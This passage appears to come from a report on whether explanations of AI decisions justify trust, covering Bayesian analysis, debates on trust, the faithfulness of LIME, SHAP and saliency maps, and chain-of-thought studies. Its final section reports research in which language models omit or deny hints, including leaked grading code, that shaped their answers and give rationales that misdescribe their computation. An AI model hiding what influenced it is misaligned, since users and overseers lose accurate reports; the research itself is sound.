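The left side is the probability that a decision is right, given that its explanation is convincing. Suppose the officer starts with 80% confidence in each decision, and that 90% of right decisions come with a convincing explanation. Out of 1,000 decisions, 800 are right and 720 of these have a convincing explanation. The effect on her confidence depends on how often the 200 wrong decisions have one too:

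| Share of wrong decisions with a convincing explanation | Right decisions with one | Wrong decisions with one | Confidence after a convincing explanation | Confidence after an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 720 | 180 | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 720 | 160 | 82% | 67% |
| 30% | 720 | 60 | 92% | 36% |

If 80% of wrong decisions have a convincing explanation, her confidence should rise only from 80% to about 82% (720 out of 880). If 30% have one, her confidence should rise to about 92% (720 out of 780). The explanation might be identical in both cases.

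The calculation is simpler with odds. Confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that the decision is right. A convincing explanation multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a convincing explanation for a right decision divided by its probability for a wrong one. If those probabilities are 90% and 80%, the ratio is 1.125 and the odds become 4.5 to 1. If they are 90% and 30%, the ratio is 3 and the odds become 12 to 1.

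Developers can therefore make explanations more persuasive and less informative at the same time. Suppose they train a language model to write better rationales, and officers now find them convincing for 99% of right decisions and 97% of wrong ones. A convincing rationale should then leave an officer about 80% confident, as she was before reading it. If it makes her 95% sure, the extra confidence is unjustified.

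An officer who reads one explanation cannot tell how often wrong decisions come with equally good explanations. To find out, someone has to collect decisions whose outcomes are known, show their explanations to similar officers, and count how many of the wrong decisions had explanations that seemed as good. Establishing how strongly an explanation indicates that a decision is right may therefore require testing.

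### Whether explanations justify a user's trust

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can justify a user's trust in an AI system. In their view, to trust someone is to stop checking on them. Checking, which they call monitoring, includes everything a doctor does to validate an output, such as asking a colleague or looking for errors in the data. A doctor who checks little because she has used a system many times and knows its typical errors fully trusts it. A doctor who checks little because the interface is pleasant to use trusts it without justification. A third doctor may believe, with good reason, that a system is useful as long as someone watches for obvious mistakes, and so continues to check.

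Their argument has four premises:

- To trust an AI system fully is to rely on it with little or no monitoring because one believes that it is trustworthy.
- An explanation contributes to a user's justified trust only if it supports the belief that the AI system itself is reliable, and thereby justifies less monitoring.
- Explanations do not show that a system is reliable. Established tests do, and they work without explanations.
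- A user who checks an output against its explanation is monitoring the system.

One paper concludes that explanations do not contribute to a user's justified trust in the AI. But it argues that they can support the trust that the public, such as a hospital's patients, places in the AI and its user together (the "AI-user dyad").

Ferrario and Loi give an example in which a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The dermatologist hesitates because the system is more accurate on average than doctors with the same experience. A post hoc method then highlights the parts of the picture that contributed most to the system's output, which are far from the lesion, so the dermatologist ignores the output. The explanation does not make the AI more reliable, and using it takes additional monitoring, but the patient probably gets a better diagnosis. Ferrario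 and Loi remark that the public can trust AI only if it can trust users *not* to trust AI fully.

The account of trust as low monitoring is disputed. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that the absence of monitoring is enough to distinguish trust from reliance, and think such disagreements quickly become a clash of intuitions. Ferrario has since broadened the account so that trust also depends on a person's confidence. In his example, a hospital requires Bob, a lung specialist, to carry out a series of checks every time he uses an AI system. Bob can't monitor less, but his trust can grow as he becomes more confident in the system. If so, an explanation could increase justified trust without reducing monitoring.

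The claim that explanations don't show reliability is also too strong. Ferrario and Loi point out that tests can establish a system's reliability without any explanation, a position close to what philosophers call computational reliabilism. They are right that nobody should prefer an explainable model tested only a few times to an opaque one that has succeeded in many more and more varied cases. But an explanation can be useful evidence even if it isn't necessary. In their own example, the explanation has to be evidence about the output. If highlights far from the lesion should lower the dermatologist's confidence, highlights on the lesion should raise it, at least a little. This follows from Bayes' rule, because her initial confidence must equal the average of the two later values, weighted by how likely each is. In the second row of the table above, for example, the weighted average of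 82% and 67% is 80%.

Ferrario and Loi could answer that this confidence concerns a single output, and that the dermatologist had to monitor the system to get it. They think explanations increase trust in future use only if developers have used them to improve the system and tests confirm the improvement. But a user can also learn from explanations of a system that stays the same. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a network is equally likely to rely on the lesion or on the background. If it relies on the lesion, the highlights fall on the lesion in 90% of cases, and if it relies on the background, they do so in 60%. If they fall on the lesion in ten independent cases in a row, the likelihood ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and her confidence that the network relies on the lesion should rise from 50% to 98%. She then has grounds to check less often what the network relies on, although she still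 doesn't know how often its diagnoses are right. In his later paper, Ferrario accepts that what Bob learns through monitoring may justify less monitoring in later cases.

Reading an explanation is a form of monitoring, but it may replace a more time-consuming one. Ferrario and Loi compare how much a user monitors with an explanation to how much she would without one. If a doctor looks at an explanation's highlights for ten seconds and, with good reason, decides against an hour's discussion with colleagues, she does less monitoring in total. Whether she has good reason depends on how well such highlights distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

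The argument about the AI and its user together depends on the claim that explanations help users catch errors. Ferrario and Loi reach this claim by reasoning alone and call for empirical tests. Such tests are necessary because explanations could also lead users to reject correct outputs. Suppose an AI system classifies 1,000 lesions as cancer or not and gets 900 right. Without explanations, a doctor accepts every output. With them, she overrules 40 of the 100 wrong outputs and 20 of the 900 right ones, so 920 diagnoses are right. If she overruled 60 of the right ones instead, only 880 diagnoses would be right.

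In this worse case the explanations are still informative, since she rejects 40% of the wrong outputs and only about 7% of the right ones. But because most outputs are right, 60 out of 100 of those with a suspicious explanation are right too. A suspicious explanation is therefore a good reason for her to order another examination, but not a good enough reason to reverse the diagnosis.

Ferrario and Loi say that it is hard to produce large amounts of test data on how doctors perform with AI systems, and that patients are unlikely to see such data. They therefore regard explainability as a useful proxy for the reliability of doctor and AI together, but it is one only if explanations improve doctors' decisions. A patient who trusts a hospital because its brochure mentions explainable AI would go on trusting it even if the doctors ignored or misread every explanation, and this trust would be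 unwarranted. Ferrario and Loi recognise that public trust might be justified without being warranted, and suggest that new institutions could audit doctors and AI systems together. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, in *Before and beyond trust*, reject a focus on public trust in medical AI as ineffective at best and inappropriate at worst.

Ferrario and Loi therefore have a good case that explainability alone does not justify checking a system less, but they have not shown that explanations can never justify a user's trust.

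### Four conditions

An explanation gives its reader good grounds for more confidence if it meets four conditions:

1. It is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that actually produced the output.
2. Its reader understands it and has a standard for telling good reasoning from bad.
3. It is discriminating, meaning that it would probably have looked different had the decision been wrong.
4. It bears on the property in which the reader wants to have confidence.

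The requirements for intrinsic trust imply that an explanation must be faithful, and that its reader must understand it and have a standard for judging it. If the explanation describes reasoning the model did not use, the reader's approval of that reasoning gives her no grounds for approving of the model's. If she has no standard, she will accept good and bad reasoning alike. People who use the system or are affected by it can rely on an inspector with the right training to read the explanations for them, although their confidence then depends on the inspector's competence and honesty.

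An explanation justifies more confidence in a decision only if it is more likely to be given when the decision is right than when it is wrong. If it is equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' rule confidence should not change. Even a faithful explanation can fail to discriminate in this way. The bank's scorecard explains every decision truly and completely, but an applicant who would have repaid and one who would have defaulted can have the same total score. That score shows that the bank applied its rule correctly, but not whether the rule was right about either applicant.

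An unfaithful explanation can also help separate correct decisions from wrong ones. A language model that writes rationales for a credit model's decisions might write weaker ones for the wrong decisions, so that a weak rationale would be a sign of error. Once someone had measured how reliable this sign is, a bank officer could use it as she would use a calibrated probability. But she could not use the stated reasons to predict how the credit model will treat other applicants, and the sign might disappear when the bank replaces the model that writes the rationales. Confidence based on the reasons themselves therefore requires faithful explanations.

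The condition about the relevant property comes from the idea of a contract. If the attributions for a refusal are faithful and give no weight to place of birth, they are evidence that the model did not use it directly. They are weak evidence about whether the refusal was correct, and weaker evidence about how the model will perform in a recession. Likewise, an engineer who fully understands the braking rule cannot tell from it alone whether the car is safe.

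The conditions apply only to confidence based on an explanation. A loan officer can have good reason to rely on a model without an explanation if it has done well in suitable tests. A refused applicant can use a counterfactual explanation to plan her next application, even if a wrong refusal would have come with an equally plausible explanation.

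## Whether feature attributions describe what the model did

The bank's scorecard is a faithful explanation because the same sum both produces and explains the decision. A post hoc explanation may describe something other than what the model did. Feature attributions are the most widely used post hoc explanations, and whether they are faithful depends heavily on how each method calculates them.

### How LIME fits a linear model

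LIME runs the model on randomly altered copies z of the applicant's data x, then fits a linear function g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b_d z_d to the outputs f(z). It chooses the coefficients that make the following sum over all the copies as small as possible:

Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + λ · (a penalty for large coefficients)

The weight w(z) increases as z gets closer to x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The person running LIME chooses how far the copies may differ from x. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, drew 100 copies per case from a narrow normal distribution centred on x.

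LIME's result can depend on how far the altered copies are from the original case. Suppose a score rises by one point for every 1,000 of income up to 30,000 and stays at 30 points above that, and an applicant earns 31,000. If LIME uses copies with incomes of 30,500 and 31,500, both scores are 30 and the coefficient for income is 0. If it uses copies with incomes of 21,000 and 41,000, the scores are 21 and 30, and the coefficient is 0.45 points per 1,000 (ignoring the penalty). Each coefficient correctly summarises the model over its range, but neither shows that the score stops rising at 30,000.

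### How Shapley values divide the output

Lloyd Shapley published the game-theoretic formula behind SHAP in 1953. In SHAP, the players are the d features. A value function v(S) gives the model's output when one knows only the features in the set S. The attribution for feature k is

φ_k = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain k. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of k, that is, how far the output moves when k joins the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before k. The attribution is therefore the average marginal contribution of k over all orders. With two features there are only two orders, and each counts for half.

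Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets four requirements. The attributions add up to the total, features that contribute equally get equal amounts, a feature that never contributes gets zero, and the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions. These requirements leave v open, however, and a credit model cannot compute a score from income alone. Someone has to decide what to put in for the features outside S, and there are two standard ways to do this:

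- The *interventional* version keeps the applicant's values for the features in S, fills in the others from randomly chosen people, and averages the outputs.
- The *conditional* version averages the outputs for people who share the applicant's values for the features in S.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in this approach. The two versions give the same result if the features are independent, but income, debt and age rarely are.

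### When a model ignores a protected trait

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. In the population, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. The case to explain is the input (1, 1), for which the model outputs 1.

| What one knows | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
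| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Setting x₂ to 1 and drawing x₁ from the population gives an average output of 0.5. Everyone in the population with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so the average output among those people is 1.

When x₂ comes first in the order, it leaves the output at 0.5 in the interventional version and raises it from 0.5 to 1 in the conditional one. When it comes second, it changes nothing in either version. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ an attribution of 0 in the interventional version and 0.25 in the conditional one. The same calculation gives x₁ 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. Two standard methods therefore give different answers about whether x₂ mattered at all. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) discusses nearly the same example, except that x₂ matches x₁ only with probability p, and describes the conditional result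 as misleading. The conditional attribution for x₂ is then (p − 0.5)/2, which is still 0.2 when the inputs match 90% of the time.

Suppose x₂ records whether a person belongs to an ethnic minority, and x₁ records whether she lives in a district where all members of the minority live and nobody else does. An output of 1 means a refusal. The interventional attribution of 0 for ethnicity is true in the sense that changing only this entry in her record would not change the output. Yet the model refuses every member of the minority and accepts everyone else. The conditional attribution of 0.25 reflects this, because her ethnicity is enough to predict the refusal. But it would also be 0.25 if the model used ethnicity and ignored the district, so an auditor cannot tell from it whether the model used ethnicity directly.

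*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) relates this choice to a debate about indirect influence, and mentions redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood and thereby by race. A bank could truthfully publish an attribution of zero for ethnicity while redlining. An auditor can check whether the minority fares worse by comparing refusal rates, without using an attribution method.

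*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the interventional version on causal grounds. Only the numbers that enter the model cause its output, whatever made them correlated in the world, so we can find out what an input does by setting it to a value. This is a good argument if the aim is to describe the model's computation faithfully. But it requires running the model on x₁ = 0 together with x₂ = 1, a combination that nobody has. A model that outputs x₁, one that outputs x₂ and one that outputs their average give the same result for every real person, yet their interventional attributions are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). The differences come entirely from cases that never occur. A realistic model would have had no training data for such cases, so its outputs there may be close to arbitrary. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the same problem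 for correlated features in general.

The conditional version avoids scoring impossible applicants, but it needs enough data on real ones. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found it highly sensitive to sparse data. In an extreme case, no two applicants in the data have exactly the same income, debt or age, so any one feature identifies the applicant and gives her exact score. The first feature considered then gets all the credit, and averaging over every order gives all the features the same attribution, whatever the model does. Practitioners therefore estimate the conditional distribution with another model. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models trained in advance on many tables for this purpose. Better estimates make the conditional values more accurate, but even an exact calculation would still give x₂ an attribution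 of 0.25.

### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

For image classifiers, an attribution is usually a saliency map, a picture highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered. Many methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the classifier's score changes when a pixel changes slightly. The maps look convincing because they often highlight the object that the network recognised.

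In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They took trained networks, including a large image classifier, and replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a map that describes what the trained network did should change a great deal.

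The plain gradient and GradCAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, and Guided GradCAM, which builds on it, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two pictures, gave a mixed result. The signs of its values became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map. The multiplication carries the picture's outline into the map, so a person who looks only at the highlighted shape may notice nothing wrong.

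In another test, the team shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new pictures, these networks were no more accurate than random guessing. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. The team also found that a simple edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produces pictures that closely resemble some saliency maps.

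The tests can show that a method is unsuitable, but passing them proves little, since a method that turned the weights into random noise would pass. Whether a method fails may also depend on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) introduced other tasks on which Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well. If a bird is the only thing with a clear outline in a photograph, even a faithful map may look like the output of an edge detector. Researchers still use the randomisation test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and the maps changed greatly once all the classifier's blocks had random weights.

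### Why methods disagree

Attribution methods can disagree even about the bank's scorecard. LIME, with a negligible penalty, recovers the scorecard's own coefficients: +1 for each 1,000 of income, −2 for each 1,000 of debt and +3 for each year in the job. SHAP gave the refused applicant −5 for income, −2 for debt and −3 for her years in the job. LIME therefore ranks her time in the job first and income last, with a positive sign, whereas SHAP ranks income first, with a negative sign. Both are exactly right, because LIME shows that another 1,000 of income would earn her a point, while SHAP shows that she loses five points by earning 5,000 less than the average applicant. LIME's ranking also depends on the units, since recording debt in hundreds would shrink its coefficient to −0.2.

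For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, to find out how often the methods disagree in practice. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They didn't expect the numbers to match, but considered it a disagreement if the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

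The team then compared six methods (LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients) on four data sets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposed rankings for some of the defendants. The methods generally disagreed more about 1,000 loan applicants, who had twenty features, than about the defendants, who had seven. On news texts, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when both scored large patches of the picture, but two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001 with each other.

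In another study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, they chose SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and the least popular method in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

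These are small samples, and the scorecard shows that two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The way people resolved the disagreements is more worrying, because someone who keeps whichever explanation matches her intuition will tend to discard the ones that could reveal a fault. The bank's engineer, for instance, might dismiss the large attribution on the date of birth as implausible and never find the typing error.

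*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more when applied to them. This could help if it leads to simpler models. But agreement produced this way isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can make the same mistake.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Refused applicants and auditors often want to know what the model would do if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large family of methods cannot guarantee an answer. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties:

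- *Completeness:* the attributions add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
- *Linearity:* if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties. The conditional version of SHAP gave 0.25 to an input that the model didn't use, so it isn't linear in this sense and the theorem doesn't cover it.

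The theorem also assumes that the input varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about. The model must come from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size are usually rich enough.

Suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution whether the score rises or falls with income near x. Let *a* be the lowest probability, over all models in the class whose score rises, that she correctly answers "rises", and *b* the corresponding probability for "falls". The theorem then states that

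a + b ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin achieves a = b = 0.5, which is just as good.

A feature attribution can satisfy completeness without showing whether an increase in that feature would raise the score. If income is a model's only input, completeness makes its attribution equal to the applicant's score minus the average score in the baseline. Suppose two such models both give 27 points at an income of 31,000. The baseline consists of people who earn less than 29,000 or more than 33,000, and both models give these people the same scores, which average 37. The attribution is then −10 under both models. But the models can differ between 29,000 and 33,000, so that near 31,000 one score rises with income and the other falls. An applicant who earns 31,000 therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether earning more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for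 models with many inputs, any local behaviour can occur together with any attribution.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that attributions are useless for every model. Further knowledge of the model can still justify the inference. If the bank has built its model so that more income never lowers the score, the applicant knows the direction of income's effect without an attribution. For linear models, most methods give the right answer. Since *a* and *b* describe the worst case, attributions might also work well on typical networks.

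To test feature attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For 20 cases from each dataset, they changed one input at a time, recorded what the network did, and compared this with predictions based on the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments, both at finding which direction to change an input and which inputs affected the output most. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The networks were small and the changes covered a tenth of each input's range, so the results might differ for other models and questions.

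People use feature attributions to judge whether a factor has an effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded that certain criteria for admitting patients had no effect on a measure of survival, because their Shapley values were near zero. But a Shapley value can also be near zero when effects cancel out.

An input that made no difference in a given case can get a large Shapley value. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who owns a home or has a guarantor, and that each is true of half the population, independently. A homeowner without a guarantor is accepted, and getting a guarantor would change nothing. Her Shapley values are 0.375 for the home and −0.125 for the missing guarantor, because the calculation also considers people who don't own a home. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that with four or more yes-or-no inputs, there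 are models and cases in which an irrelevant input gets the largest value. An input is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that is enough to determine the output.

### Simple explanations of complex models

Even a better method than LIME or SHAP could not give a simple explanation of a complex model without omitting something. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Rao proves that if g is less complex than f by more than a fixed constant, the two must differ on at least one input. If g matched f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g.

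The result is weaker than it may sound, because it only requires the explanation and the model to differ on one input. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible cases, and a simple rule could match it on all but one. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog essay on AI assurance, points out that a simple explanation of a model for retinal scans might fail only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. If the patients or the equipment change, the explanation could start to fail on real cases. A large number of parameters also doesn't prove that a model is complex in Rao's sense. A much shorter program might compute the same thing as the 1,650 trees in Pratama and Tseng's credit model.

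Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the argument to systems with random outputs, such as language models, and take the difficulty of the task into account. Leaving out small terms, they prove that

(prediction error) + (length of the explanation) ≥ (complexity of the task)

The prediction error is the logarithm of perplexity, which is low when the system gives high probability to the answers that occur. The task's complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question. If the task is complex and the system performs well, the explanation must be long, and nobody can read or remember a very long one.

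This applies only to *completely* faithful explanations, ones that would let someone compute the probability of every output for every input. A loan officer who wants to know why the model refused one applicant needs far less. Rao likewise argues that an explanation of the model's behaviour in a limited region can be much simpler than one of the whole model. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

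### Attributions as answers to precise questions

Sarpong and Commey maintain that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a result means something only relative to them. This also suggests how to defend attributions. If a user states her question precisely, she can often find a method that answers it faithfully. The refused applicant, the bank and its auditors might have the following questions:

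| Question | Suitable answer |
|---|---|
| How much did each entry in her record move the score away from the average? | Interventional Shapley values |
| How much does each entry reveal about her score, given how the entries go together in the population? | Conditional Shapley values |
| What would a slightly higher income do? | The gradient, or LIME with a narrow neighbourhood |
| Would 3,000 more in income reverse the refusal? | The model's output for the higher income |
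| Does the bank refuse one group more often? | The refusal rates of the groups |

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) supports with experiments the distinction between the first two rows. For loan applicants, interventional values were the better guide to changing the model's prediction. For biological data, where the goal was to find which features matter in nature, conditional values identified more of them when the model used only a few of many correlated features. Interventional values did better when the model spread its weights over correlated features, so the choice of model matters as well as the choice of method.

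To find out how a model responds to changed inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it on those inputs, which can take many runs. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether small changes to ten pixels, where a watermark might be, alter a network's output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect with a probability of over 90% and no false alarms. The applicant's question about 3,000 more in income takes one run, but only the bank can do it.

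Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind them. A loan officer needs the same information, since a table of SHAP values looks the same whichever version produced it. A provider that controls the method, the baseline and the model can make its explanations look harmless.

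## Whether language models report their own reasoning

SHAP and LIME explain a model from the outside, by querying it. A language model can also generate an explanation of its own answer, but it does so the way it generates all its text, by adding one likely piece after another. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. The explanation may therefore be no more accurate than one from an outside method, though people might expect it to be.

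### How an answer and its rationale can have different causes

Suppose a bank asks a language model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and then to explain the estimate briefly. The model writes the explanation after the estimate, so the explanation cannot have caused the estimate. The explanation may still be true, but the model could also have based it on what people usually write about applicants with low incomes, regardless of what led to the estimate.

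A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and processes that text as it continues, so the text can influence the answer. But the model also processes the question, and may compute the answer directly from that. To find out how much the chain of thought matters, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut it short or inserted a mistake, then let the model answer. In their paper, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they report that the answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever changed on others. If the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, the text probably contributed little to it.

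Researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared a model's description of its method with the computation itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers replaced parts of the network with an approximation that is easier to read, and followed which patterns of activity influenced which others. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together these give 95.

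When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. It probably gave this answer because it had learned to describe addition from the many accounts of the school method that people have written. But it had to develop its own way of producing sums during training. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares reasoning traces to what a tutor might tell a student, and the model's explanation is a good lesson in arithmetic.

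This tracing method relies on a readable approximation that can differ from the original network, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example shows that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

### Tests with hints

Researchers can estimate how often without tracing the computation, if they add a cause of their own and check whether the model mentions it. They first ask a multiple-choice question in the ordinary way. Then they ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then read the chain of thought and calculate

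disclosure rate = (influenced answers whose text acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

Some answers would have switched to the hinted option by chance, even without the hint. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, while about 20 switch to each of the other wrong options. Roughly 20 of the 300 probably switched by chance, which leaves 280 influenced by the hint. If 70 texts acknowledge the hint, the disclosure rate is 70/280, or 25%.

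Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now very old models, on 13 reasoning tasks. In one version, they gave the models several solved examples with the options arranged so that the correct answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for the new question too, and gave plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration that features of a prompt can systematically influence a model without appearing in its explanations.

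Developers had not trained those early models to reason at length before answering. They have trained more recent ones, called reasoning models, to do so, and one might hope that the text of a reasoning model is more faithful because it does more of the work. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint:

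- a user's opinion about the answer
- an earlier answer attributed to the model itself
- a visual mark on the right option in a set of examples
- an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata
- grading code that gave the answer away
- a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access

Claude acknowledged the hints it had used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models acknowledged them less often on a harder set of questions. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the hints as pointing to wrong answers, so the models were often defending a mistake. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

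A larger study of this kind, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. It separates the thinking text from the final answer that a user normally reads. The researchers collected 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
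| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In both (the remainder) | 32.3% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The thinking text acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, far more often than in Anthropic's study. This doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more faithful, because the two studies used different models, and counting any mention of a hint gives a higher rate than counting only statements that the model relied on it. The gap between the thinking text and the final answer is easier to interpret because both come from the same models and cases. A loan officer who read only the final answer would have learned of the hint in a third of cases. The gap varied widely by model and hint, and exceeded 90% for some combinations.

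Reasoning models sometimes deny an influence on their answers instead of just omitting it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes earlier research in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, though their answers clearly depended on one.

Hints are artificial, and a model that doesn't mention one might still explain its ordinary decisions well. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports tests without hints. In one, the researchers asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time, so at least one argument was a justification for an answer that had some other cause.

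The same team looked for "illogical shortcuts", steps in a mathematical solution that are clearly invalid but presented as sound. To test whether the models could recognise such steps, they had each model grade its own solutions in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, flagged an illogical step in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed a shortcut. The team interprets results like this as suggesting that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so its 13 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Finding a mistake when asked to look for one also doesn't show that anything in the network detected it while the model was writing the solution.

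### Whether an incomplete chain of thought is still useful

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from such findings that written rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They are insufficient because a fluent and sensible text can misdescribe the computation, and unnecessary because researchers can study a model in other ways, such as changing its internal activity and observing the effect. Barez and colleagues object to treating a chain of thought as an explanation without checking it by other means, but not to using chains of thought, which often improve performance and help users follow an answer.

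Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests wrongly count incomplete texts as unfaithful. A network performs a huge number of operations in parallel, and any readable account has to leave out most of them. They found that many texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half in some models. They also found that models mention hints far more often when they can generate more text.

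A rationale can be incomplete without being false. If a lender refused an applicant partly because of her short time in the job, a rationale that cites only her income and debts is incomplete. If the refusal didn't depend on her income at all, the same rationale is false. A hint test, which checks whether a model's stated reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer, would treat both as failures. A hint that the answer is C can also lead the model to write an argument for C, which then produces the answer C, without the hint appearing in the text.

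But saying that a model's explanation is merely incomplete is a weak defence in these tests, because they count only cases in which the hint changed the answer. An applicant would hardly be satisfied with a true account of ten minor factors that omitted the one that decided her case. Lack of space cannot explain every omission either, because Chen and colleagues found longer explanations where the hint was missing.

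The argument for chains of thought is stronger when a model cannot do the task without them. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in a row before it must produce the next piece of text. If a task needs more steps than that, the network has to write down an intermediate result and use it in the next pass, so some of the computation must run through the text.

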